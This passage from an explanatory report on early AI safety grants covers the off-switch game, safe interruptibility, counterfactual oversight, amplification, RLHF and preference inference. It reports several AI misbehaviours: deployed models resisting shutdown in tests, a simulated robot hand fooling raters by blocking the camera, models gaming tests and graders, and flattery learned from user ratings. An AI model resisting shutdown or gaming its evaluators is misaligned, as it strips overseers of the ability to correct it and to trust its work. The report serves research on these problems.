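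The paper is on FLI's list, and its acknowledgements include FLI, two US defence research programmes and two Berkeley centres. FLI also lists a graduate course on "Human-Compatible AI" that Russell taught with Tom Griffiths and Anca Dragan in spring 2016.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about its goal could remove a machine's reason to resist being switched off. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

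A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. The robot's three options are therefore worth:

- acting: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

Here E means the average over the robot's probabilities. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

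Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains from waiting because it learns something about U from the human's decision. If the switch were pressed at random, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which is never more than the larger of the two. In earlier work on the same problem, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues achieved at best an agent that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues went further by showing that a robot can have a positive reason to keep its switch.

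The paper is on FLI's 2017 list, and FLI is one of five funders named in its acknowledgements. It appeared in November 2016, a year before FLI opened its second competition, so the support almost certainly came from the 2015 round.

### Safely interruptible agents

Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute took another approach in the same year. The institute was also the Oxford base of the policy centre that FLI funded. FLI lists their paper, so it counts as an output of the round, but FLI does not appear in the paper's acknowledgements.

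In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagined a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so a trip is worth only 0.5 on average and it learns to stay indoors. The owner wanted to protect the robot from rain but accidentally taught it to avoid the more important job. A robot could learn to disable its shutdown button by the same process.

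Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's behaviour, so that it is no longer an event in the agent's world. After a history h, the agent chooses action a with probability

q(h) π′(a | h) + (1 − q(h)) π(a | h),

where π is the agent's own policy, π′ is the one imposed on it (such as "stop moving"), and q(h) is the probability of a takeover. Operators choose when to interrupt, but a cap keeps q below 1 at first. Without the cap, an agent that always had to stop at the same place could never explore what lay beyond it.

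An agent is safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt it and what to make it do instead, the cap can rise to 1 slowly enough that π still becomes optimal for a world with no further interruptions. More exactly, if interruptions stopped at a given point in the interrupted history, the gap in future reward between π and the best possible policy must shrink to zero as that point gets later.

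Whether a learning algorithm passes this test can depend on one term. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, they move the estimate towards these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

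Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the agent will choose its best action next, so a forced action does not lower the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the environment is finite and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, because forced actions enter its estimates and make states where interruptions happen look worse. Replacing the forced action in Sarsa's update formula with one drawn from the agent's own policy fixes the problem.

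They also proved a weaker version of the result, in which the gap vanishes only on average over time, for an idealised agent that can learn any computable, deterministic environment. This was a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. They left open whether the approach extends to algorithms that adjust a policy without estimating values, and how to make an agent prepare for a shutdown it knows is coming.

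The two approaches to corrigibility differ in how the machine interprets an interruption. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is evidence about the goal, so the machine has a reason to preserve the switch. A safely interruptible agent learns nothing about its goal from an interruption. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), off-policy learners such as Q-learning behave as if they will always act optimally in future, which amounts to ignoring the possibility that anyone will change them.

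Ignoring interruptions during learning works even if the person at the switch is foolish or the machine has a poor model of people. But Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the operator had already designed a correct reward function. If the function is wrong, the agent repeats the mistake as soon as it regains control. The off-switch game addresses the problem of wrong goals directly, but it requires stronger assumptions about people and about the machine's beliefs.

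### The dispute over deference

One of those assumptions is that people choose well. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, regardless of the stakes, deferring in the example above is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e. This is better than switching off as long as the human errs less than about 43% of the time.

A more confident machine tolerates much less human error. If it assigns probability 0.99 to the action being worth +10 and 0.01 to its being worth −20, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to a perfect human is worth 9.9. A human error rate of 2% makes acting without permission the better choice. Acting is also better if asking reduces the payoff by more than 0.2, for example by taking up the human's time. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note that the original results require that asking for human feedback doesn't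 reduce the payoff.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that the advantage of deferring is

σ² × (how strongly the human's choice responds to U) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess).

A machine has more reason to defer to a person when it is uncertain what the person wants and the person is competent, and less reason when it is confident or the person interferes arbitrarily. One reply to the objection that such a machine may refuse to defer is that sometimes it should. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. This is sensible when the machine's estimate of the person is right, but it means that a person's access to the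 off switch depends on that estimate.

Ryan Carey, with support from MIRI, developed this worry into a stronger objection, that the machine's model of what people want may itself contain a mistake. In an example from his paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of machines, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. Such a machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever anyone orders, even though it is still uncertain about θ.

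Faulty machines meet the bad case 5% of the time, which lowers their average value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, using these machines does more harm than good. An off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it. But if engineers hard-code obedience, the human can order the machine to take the safe action and then shut down. Working machines then yield 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9.

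Even hard-coding a machine to obey a shutdown command fails if the machine can avoid situations where the command is available. Carey also tried compensating the machine for the reward it loses by shutting down. This worked if avoiding the command slightly reduced the machine's reward, but failed if avoiding it slightly increased the reward.

This objection does not refute the off-switch game's theorem, which assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that an overconfident machine would be difficult to correct, and they named mistaken models as a subject for future work. But they also showed that making a machine as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem, because it would then be of little use. Carey's conclusion seems right for engineering, because people need an off switch most when the rest of the design has failed. The switch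 should therefore depend on as little of that design as possible, ideally on one small module that engineers can verify.

Another objection is that deference may be temporary. As the machine learns, σ² shrinks, and so does the advantage of deferring. When the machine is certain of U, it gains nothing by asking even a perfect human, and any chance of human error makes asking worse than not asking. If the machine has learned what people want, this does no harm by the standard of the game. The danger is that the machine may be certain but wrong, which people cannot easily detect from outside.

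Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if the machine can learn from sources other than the person at the switch, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where else the machine can get information and on how well calibrated its uncertainty is.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions the framework's basic assumption that people have a single reward function to learn. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. If so, no correct θ exists, and a machine that is unsure which θ is right is still wrong to assume that one of them is. The off-switch paper assumes that the human acts at least roughly according to a utility function. The theory could drop this assumption for a simple choice between allowing and blocking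 an action, because the machine only needs the person's decision to be a good guide. The objection is much more serious for a machine that plans over years on behalf of many people.

### Partial information and larger games

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber and colleagues, at the Berkeley centre where Russell works, dropped that assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is in the old or the new format. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

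| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user cannot tell which code it has. On version 1.0, agreeing is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, agreeing is worth +2 on average, so the user agrees. The average over all four cases is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best joint plan therefore has the assistant act without asking half the time, even though both share the same goal and the user is perfectly rational.

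If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues found games in which giving the human more information, giving the machine less, or allowing limited communication made the machine defer less often. A machine that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. This is a serious limitation, since people most want an off switch for machines that know more than they do.

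Other researchers have made assistance games much larger. Earlier versions had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see, and their shared reward rises by one point for each correct block and falls by one for each incorrect block. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early attempts to help were wrong and lost points.

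AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts the finished house and the player's next actions, and a search program uses these predictions to plan. The team trained it with a simulated player based on recordings of five people. Working with that simulated player, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% and saved about four actions.

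Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. If a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others. It thus learned from correction, as the theory predicts, but the study did not test whether it would let people switch it off. Russell and Dragan co-wrote this later study, but Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation funded it.

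According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), existing algorithms for large assistance games work well in practice, but designing ones that provably learn to play optimally has remained an open problem. The paper proposes a method for a narrower class, communication games.

There is little sign that deployed language models use any of this. Developers mostly train them to produce answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an alternative but leave it to future work. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over many turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less reason to make bad work look good, since the judge would be given the real task.

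*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) cites tests in which the deployed models Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown, contrary to the behavior recommended in the off-switch game. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than when it was in the user's message. These results do not refute the theorem, because the models were not built to be uncertain about a user's goal in the way it requires.

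Developers can also reward deference directly during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* credits Paul Christiano, another 2015 grantee, with the idea that such training could make corrigibility stable, and treats this idea as the strongest reply to the doubts it raises. The approach doesn't require a correct prior over human preferences, but it works only if the trained behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training.

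## Proposals for human oversight and the route to training on human feedback

Paul Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley when FLI awarded the project $50,000. The proposal, summarised on the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) page, sought a middle way between involving a person in every decision and letting a system pursue a goal without supervision. Human involvement becomes more limiting and expensive as AI becomes more capable, while an unsupervised system is dangerous if its goal is wrong or incomplete. Christiano wanted a system guided by what a human operator would have decided if asked. Such a system only has to predict a person's judgement, rather than work out their whole reward function as the robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does.

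### An operator who is rarely consulted

Christiano described the mechanism in an essay, *Human in the counterfactual loop*. A program that trades shares, for example, might make a million decisions a day. For each decision it tosses an electronic coin that comes up heads once in 100,000 times. If the coin comes up heads, a person receives the relevant information and judges the decision, possibly long afterwards. For every decision, the program predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and treats that prediction as the person's actual feedback. About ten decisions a day reach the person, and the program learns from the difference between its predictions and the real judgements.

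A simple trading rule might buy any share likely to rise by tomorrow, including one that is about to be frozen or that would be illegal to buy. The designers do not have to foresee each of these cases if the program can predict that the operator would object.

Checking a random sample of decisions also deals with distribution shift. Any decision may become a training example, and it is chosen only after the program has acted. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that a program that cannot predict which decisions will be chosen therefore cannot distinguish training cases from those it meets in use. If it behaves well in training, it must also behave well in use.

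This guarantee covers typical behaviour much better than rare disasters. If the trading program makes one terrible decision a day, the operator will see one about every 100,000 days, or 270 years. Even then, the review may come too late to prevent the harm.

The first of two problems the proposal named was that the system might predict the operator's judgement wrongly. Christiano replied that predicting a person never requires superhuman ability, so good enough predictors should exist by the time AI reaches roughly human level. The predicted judgement might even be better than a live one, because an operator who reviews ten decisions a day can think about each for hours. Christiano suggested testing whether a machine or a hurried person better predicts the result of long deliberation. Christiano thought an autonomous weapon that passed this test could meet the most common human-rights objections,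 but that the more serious danger was that such weapons would make killing easy.

The second problem was that some tasks are too complex for the operator to judge well without help, so even a perfect prediction of the operator's judgement would be of little use.

### Approval instead of goals

In December 2014, Christiano had already proposed a related idea, "approval-directed" agents. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015), FLI made its first grant payments nine months later, so the grant cannot have paid for this idea, but the funded work built on it.

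Approval-directed agents are attractive because mistakes should do less damage. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. An approval-directed agent with a lazy overseer does lazy work, and it has no reason to disable its off switch unless it expects the overseer to approve.

The overseer's ratings still need to reflect the stakes. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, the agent takes the detour, because driving across has an expected rating of only 0.99.

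The drawback is that the overseer's judgement limits the agent. In chess, it would play moves that look good to the overseer, even if it could find better ones. If the agent searches widely enough, it may also find actions that the overseer would mistakenly rate highly.

### Amplification

Christiano's answer was to strengthen the overseer along with the agent. Start with a weak agent, A₀, that a person can supervise directly. Then give the person several copies of A₀ as assistants. Faced with a plan for a new railway, the person might ask one copy to check the costs, another the flood risk and another the timetable, and combine their answers. The person and assistants together should judge better than either could alone. Engineers then train a new agent, A₁, to match the team's answers or earn its approval. A₁ does quickly what the team did slowly, and copies of A₁ become the assistants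 in the next round. In general,

Aₙ₊₁ = an agent trained on the judgements of (person + copies of Aₙ).

Christiano called the first step amplification and the second distillation. If each question splits into ten parts, a single answer after four rounds represents a tree of 10,000 smaller questions, although no person works through the whole tree.

The scheme assumes that people can divide hard tasks into easier ones, and that each new agent preserves the intentions of the team that trained it. The first assumption is doubtful for skills that people acquire by long immersion and cannot explain. The second must hold very reliably. If an answer depends on 100 smaller answers, each independently correct 99% of the time, all 100 are correct only 37% of the time. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI objected that replies to one difficulty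 seemed to make others worse, and that no concrete setup appeared to solve them all at once. It is reasonable to ask a safety proposal for such a setup. Christiano had described a research programme whose parts did not yet exist.

In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the method on five small computing problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The system learned to solve them without seeing the correct answers to the hard cases. But these problems are easy to divide into smaller questions, and a simple program did the dividing instead of a person. The experiment showed that the training loop can work, though it did not test whether the loop preserves human judgement.

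An overseer may also be smarter than the agent without knowing everything the agent knows. For example, a teacher who writes better than a student may still not notice that the student copied an essay. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem, and MIRI included it among eight research topics in Taylor (2016). Christiano returned to much the same problem in a 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check.

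### What the grant paid for

Christiano published most of these ideas as online essays, which probably explains why FLI's annual reports list nothing for the grant. Some of the later essays on amplification credit FLI's first grant round.

The clearest output is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes five practical research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. The acknowledgements credit FLI grant 2015-143898 with supporting Christiano, one of six authors from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of the five problems, "scalable oversight", is close to the subject of the grant. Ideally, a cleaning robot would satisfy an owner who spent hours inspecting the flat, but no owner can do that after every job. Amodei and colleagues suggested training agents that see their true reward only occasionally and must learn to predict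 it the rest of the time.

### Learning from comparisons

Christiano finished the doctorate in 2017, moved to OpenAI and, according to Filan (2021), eventually ran its language model alignment team. In June 2017, Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to teach AI systems tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or define.

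An agent starts by acting more or less at random. A person watches pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each moment a score that would explain these choices. If the scores in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model assumes that

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

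If two clips have equal total predicted scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being the one the person prefers. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Meanwhile, the agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted score. The person compares clips of the agent's new behaviour, and these comparisons keep correcting the reward model as the agent improves.

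With 700 human comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well on most tasks as robots trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games, with about 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded progress before the agent could overtake other cars. It did badly at Q*bert. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function.

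The method shares its main parts with Christiano's 2015 proposal, including a learned predictor of human judgement and a small number of real judgements collected during use. An experiment also confirmed the value of continual checking. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

There are also important differences. The team mostly chose clips on which several reward models disagreed, which uses people's time efficiently but loses the guarantee that random sampling provides. The agent seeks the highest total score over time, so it pursues a learned goal, whereas an approval-directed agent would choose each action by its predicted rating. Other researchers had trained agents on human comparisons several years earlier.

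The paper is later work, connected to the grant by its first author and by strongly similar ideas. Its date alone does not rule out FLI support, since FLI's longest grants ran until August 2018, but it acknowledges support from OpenAI and DeepMind and does not mention FLI.

OpenAI's announcement of the paper warned of a failure in which a simulated robot hand, meant to grasp an object, instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera. The people giving feedback rewarded this because the hand appeared to be grasping the object.

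### Reading a user's examples for intent

Long Ouyang's project also dealt with human intentions, but in program synthesis, where a user gives a few examples of what a program should do and software finds a program that fits them. The result can be too literal. In the project summary on the Future of Life Institute's programme page, a request for a "word that starts with the letter a" returns just "a". Ouyang wanted to build pragmatics, the study of how listeners go beyond literal meaning, into the software. The institute's *Democratizing Programming* page calls the method recursive Bayesian inference, meaning that the software reasons about a user who is reasoning about the software.

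Suppose a user wants a program that accepts either every word or only words beginning with "a", and can give one example, "apple" or "dog". Both programs accept "apple", so a literal synthesizer gives each a probability of 50%. A user who wants the "a" program has to choose "apple". One who wants the program that accepts every word would do better with "dog", which rules out the "a" program. If that user picks examples in proportion to how likely a literal synthesizer is to infer the right program, the odds of "dog" against "apple" are 1 to ½, so the user chooses "apple" a third of the time. On seeing "apple", the software should therefore favour the "a" program by 1 to ⅓, a probability of 75%. If the user chooses examples expecting the software to make this inference, and the software accounts for that, the probability rises to 83%.

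Real users may not reason like this, so Ouyang and the psychologist Michael Frank studied how people teach. In *Pedagogical Learning* (2017), they asked people to explain text patterns by giving example strings. People gave clusters of similar strings, which help a learner identify the difference that matters. A learning program that used a model of this teaching did better, though Ouyang and Frank presented this only as a proof of concept. In August 2017, Ouyang told the Future of Life Institute (2017) that the goal was still to produce a "pragmatic synthesizer" that people could use.

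The idea was still taught in 2023, when the lecture slides for Stanford's *Code Generation* presented program synthesis as pragmatic communication just before turning to language models. But several groups drew on the same linguistic theory, so the slides are weak evidence of Ouyang's influence.

### Instruction-following language models

OpenAI next used learning from comparisons for text. Christiano's *Publications* page lists the main steps. Ouyang co-authored the 2020 and 2021 papers.

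In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on human comparisons of its answers. To stop it drifting into text that fooled the reward model, they subtracted a penalty from the score r(x, y) of an answer y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Even so, models trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries learned mainly to copy whole sentences from the article. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the raters, who were short of time, had apparently treated copying as a sign of accuracy.

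Nisan Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked more closely with their raters in 2020. People preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts to those the posters had written. But when the team optimised too hard against the reward model, its scores kept rising while people's opinion of the summaries fell.

The 2021 paper, by Jeff Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, is the most closely related to amplification. A model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, until a single summary remained. Raters could judge each step without reading the whole book. The results matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5% of books.

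*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Ouyang (first author), Christiano and others, introduced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scored answers during reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and preferred the full-sized version in about 85% of comparisons. The full-sized version also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks that supplied the relevant text, but it was no less biased. ChatGPT, released that November, used much the same training method.

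InstructGPT is not an output of the FLI round. OpenAI funded it more than three years after the last grant ended, and its method comes from the 2017 paper. The central idea of Ouyang's grant was to model explicitly why a user chose certain words. InstructGPT has no such model and learns from ratings of answers instead. Ouyang's interest in getting computers to do what people mean did carry over. FLI supported a researcher who later did important work, but nothing in the papers suggests that the work depended on the grant.

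### Learning to satisfy the grader

As of 2026, human ratings are only one part of how developers train language models. Models also grade one another's answers against written principles, and automatic tests check code and mathematics. These methods are cheaper than human judgement, but they can also reward the wrong thing, as when a model writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Human approval remains unreliable too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and attributed part of the problem to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

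Amplification was meant to help people judge work they could not assess alone, but no developer has shown that it keeps a model honest when the model is more capable than its overseers. Christiano warned of the underlying problem in a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*. Training makes AI better at achieving what people can measure, which may move further from what they want as systems become more capable. Researchers have repeatedly documented models gaming their scores, from the robot hand of 2017 onwards, but they still disagree about whether such behaviour will lead to a loss of human control.

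## Inferring preferences from people who plan badly

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume that people do what is best for them, apart from random slips. If a person smokes every day while wishing to quit, the smoking does not look like a random slip, so the algorithm infers that the person wants to smoke. It may correctly predict that the person will keep smoking and still be wrong about what they value.

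Owain Evans of Oxford used a 2015 grant to work on this problem with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman of Stanford. Their 2015 paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describes an algorithm that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and lapses of self-control together. The acknowledgements credit the FLI grant with supporting all three authors. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* page, a conference accepted the paper in autumn 2015. Much of the research must therefore have been done before the grant money arrived.

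### Noise, ignorance and temptation

Evans and colleagues started from the usual model of random slips, in which

probability of choosing action a ∝ e^(α × expected utility of a).

Utility is the value of an outcome to the person. When α is 0, the person chooses at random, and when α is large, the person almost always picks the best action. The formula makes large mistakes rarer than small ones, but it doesn't make a person repeat the same mistake.

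They also gave the simulated person false beliefs. The person assigns a probability to each relevant fact, such as whether a shop is open, and plans with those probabilities instead of the truth. The person updates them by Bayes' rule after new observations.

They also added hyperbolic discounting, a model from psychology and economics in which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 = $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 = $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is available immediately and the $110 is still a day away, which makes it worth 110/2 = $55, so the person takes the $100. The discounting in ordinary reinforcement learning never causes this reversal, because each extra day multiplies the value by the same factor γ.

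A planner may or may not foresee these changes of mind. In the model, the value of an action at delay d is

U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of what follows, at delay d + 1.

The planner has to predict its own later choices to work out what will follow from an action. A "Naive" planner predicts those choices as if rewards will look as distant then as they do now. A "Sophisticated" planner resets the delay to zero for each later choice, as it will when it makes that choice.

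### One walk, two preferences

Evans and colleagues illustrated this with people walking to lunch. In a simple numerical version, Alice can reach a doughnut shop in two steps down a side street. A vegetarian café is six steps away along another road, which passes a second doughnut shop after three steps. She values doughnuts at 10 and the café at 28, and k = 1.

| Alice's position | Nearest doughnuts | Café |
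|---|---|---|
| Start | 10/3 = 3.3 | 28/7 = 4.0 |
| One step before the shop on the road | 10/2 = 5.0 | 28/5 = 5.6 |
| At that shop's door | 10/1 = 10.0 | 28/4 = 7.0 |

Alice is Naive, so she sets off for the café and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth has the same tastes but is Sophisticated. She knows that on the direct road she would end up eating doughnuts after three steps, which is worth only 2.5 to her now. A detour that avoids the shop and reaches the café in seven steps is worth 28/8 = 3.5, so she takes it. If the detour were one step longer, she would go straight to the nearest doughnuts.

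Suppose an algorithm is given only Alice's path and models her mistakes as random slips. Walking slightly further than necessary to get doughnuts would be a much smaller mistake than eating there when she wanted the café. Small mistakes are more likely, so the algorithm infers that she prefers doughnuts. An algorithm that treats Alice as Naive infers from the same path that she prefers the café. If doughnuts are worth 10, the café must be worth more than 23.3 for her to pass up the nearest shop, and less than 40 for her to stop at the next one.

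The full algorithm compares many combinations of preferences, beliefs, planner type, k and α, without settling on either assumption in advance. It gives each combination a probability proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed path under that combination. For Alice's path, the leading explanations are a Naive planner and a very high level of noise. If Beth's detour also passes a closed noodle shop, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

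In another example, a person ate doughnuts at two lunches and took Beth's roundabout route to the café at a third. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could only treat the café trip as noise. The 59% figure rises as the algorithm's initial estimate of noise falls.

### How the algorithm compared with people

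Nobody can check what an imaginary diner really wanted, so Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm with human observers. In one experiment, 120 people in two groups saw either Alice's path or Beth's and rated four explanations for it from 1 to 3. The explanations they rated highest were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. But temptation was the obvious explanation left, because they knew that the diner had accurate information and had already seen evidence from two earlier lunches that the diner preferred the café.

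Another experiment removed both hints and asked people to explain the paths in their own words; 31 people explained Alice's and 40 explained Beth's. The algorithm's top three kinds of explanation for each path were the same as people's. This time, temptation ranked below false beliefs (Alice did not know about the nearer shop) and plain preferences (she liked the other shop's doughnuts more). Temptation explains such a path only if the values fall in a narrow range, as in the example above. The experiment is therefore better evidence for modelling false beliefs than for modelling hyperbolic discounting.

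Finally, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 27 of them (54%) thought the diner preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to establish what most people would say. The figure also can't be compared directly with the algorithm's 59%, which is a degree of confidence rather than a share of people. The result does show that many people do more than count choices, since the diner chose doughnuts at two of the three lunches.

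Evans's team promised in the project summary published by the Future of Life Institute to test its algorithms on real-world data and to compare the algorithms' inferences with people's own judgements of their preferences. The paper did neither, and it named more realistic settings and a better standard than human guesses as priorities for later work.

The project also produced a free online textbook at agentmodels.org, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2016). Readers write a person's decision-making as a short program that turns preferences and beliefs into choices. The programming language, WebPPL, can then infer from observed choices the preferences that would make them likely. The book covers single decisions, then long plans in uncertain surroundings, then biased planners, and readers can edit and run the code in a web browser. The Future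 of Humanity Institute, where Evans worked, credited grants from FLI and from Alexander Tamas. The *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* teaching page of MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines recommends the book. The book's source files were still receiving updates in June 2026.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

Evans's algorithm chooses among explanations that its designers supplied. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an algorithm could infer without them. Stuart Armstrong was Evans's colleague at Oxford, but the paper acknowledges other funders, so it is not an output of the FLI round.

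They divided a person into a reward function R, which covers everything the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. To make the problem as easy as possible, they supposed that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, all of these explanations fit Alice perfectly:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever she wants.
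- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and plans perfectly.
- She hates everything she does, and always picks the worst action available.

More observation cannot rule any of them out, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. For any reward function, some planner turns it into Alice's behaviour. A machine that tried to help her without further assumptions could do great harm, because whatever it did, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

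Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any planner and reward function together determine the person's behaviour, so the pair cannot be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The three absurd explanations consist of that description plus a few lines of code, so they are among the simplest possible. A realistic explanation also has to include how far each choice departs from the person's interests, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and for wine.

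That last step is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, and the comparison assumes a reasonable programming language. A related result does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing both parts of the true explanation gives a person who wants the opposite of what they really want and plans as badly as possible to get it. This explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its program is only slightly longer. A machine therefore cannot rely on simplicity even to determine whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

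Evans's conclusions about Alice may still be right, but they rest partly on assumptions that watching her could never confirm, such as that she is not trying to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. The experiments with human observers are therefore more useful for checking whether the algorithm's assumptions match people's than for testing its accuracy. But people's agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cited a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

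### Added assumptions, learned biases and other evidence

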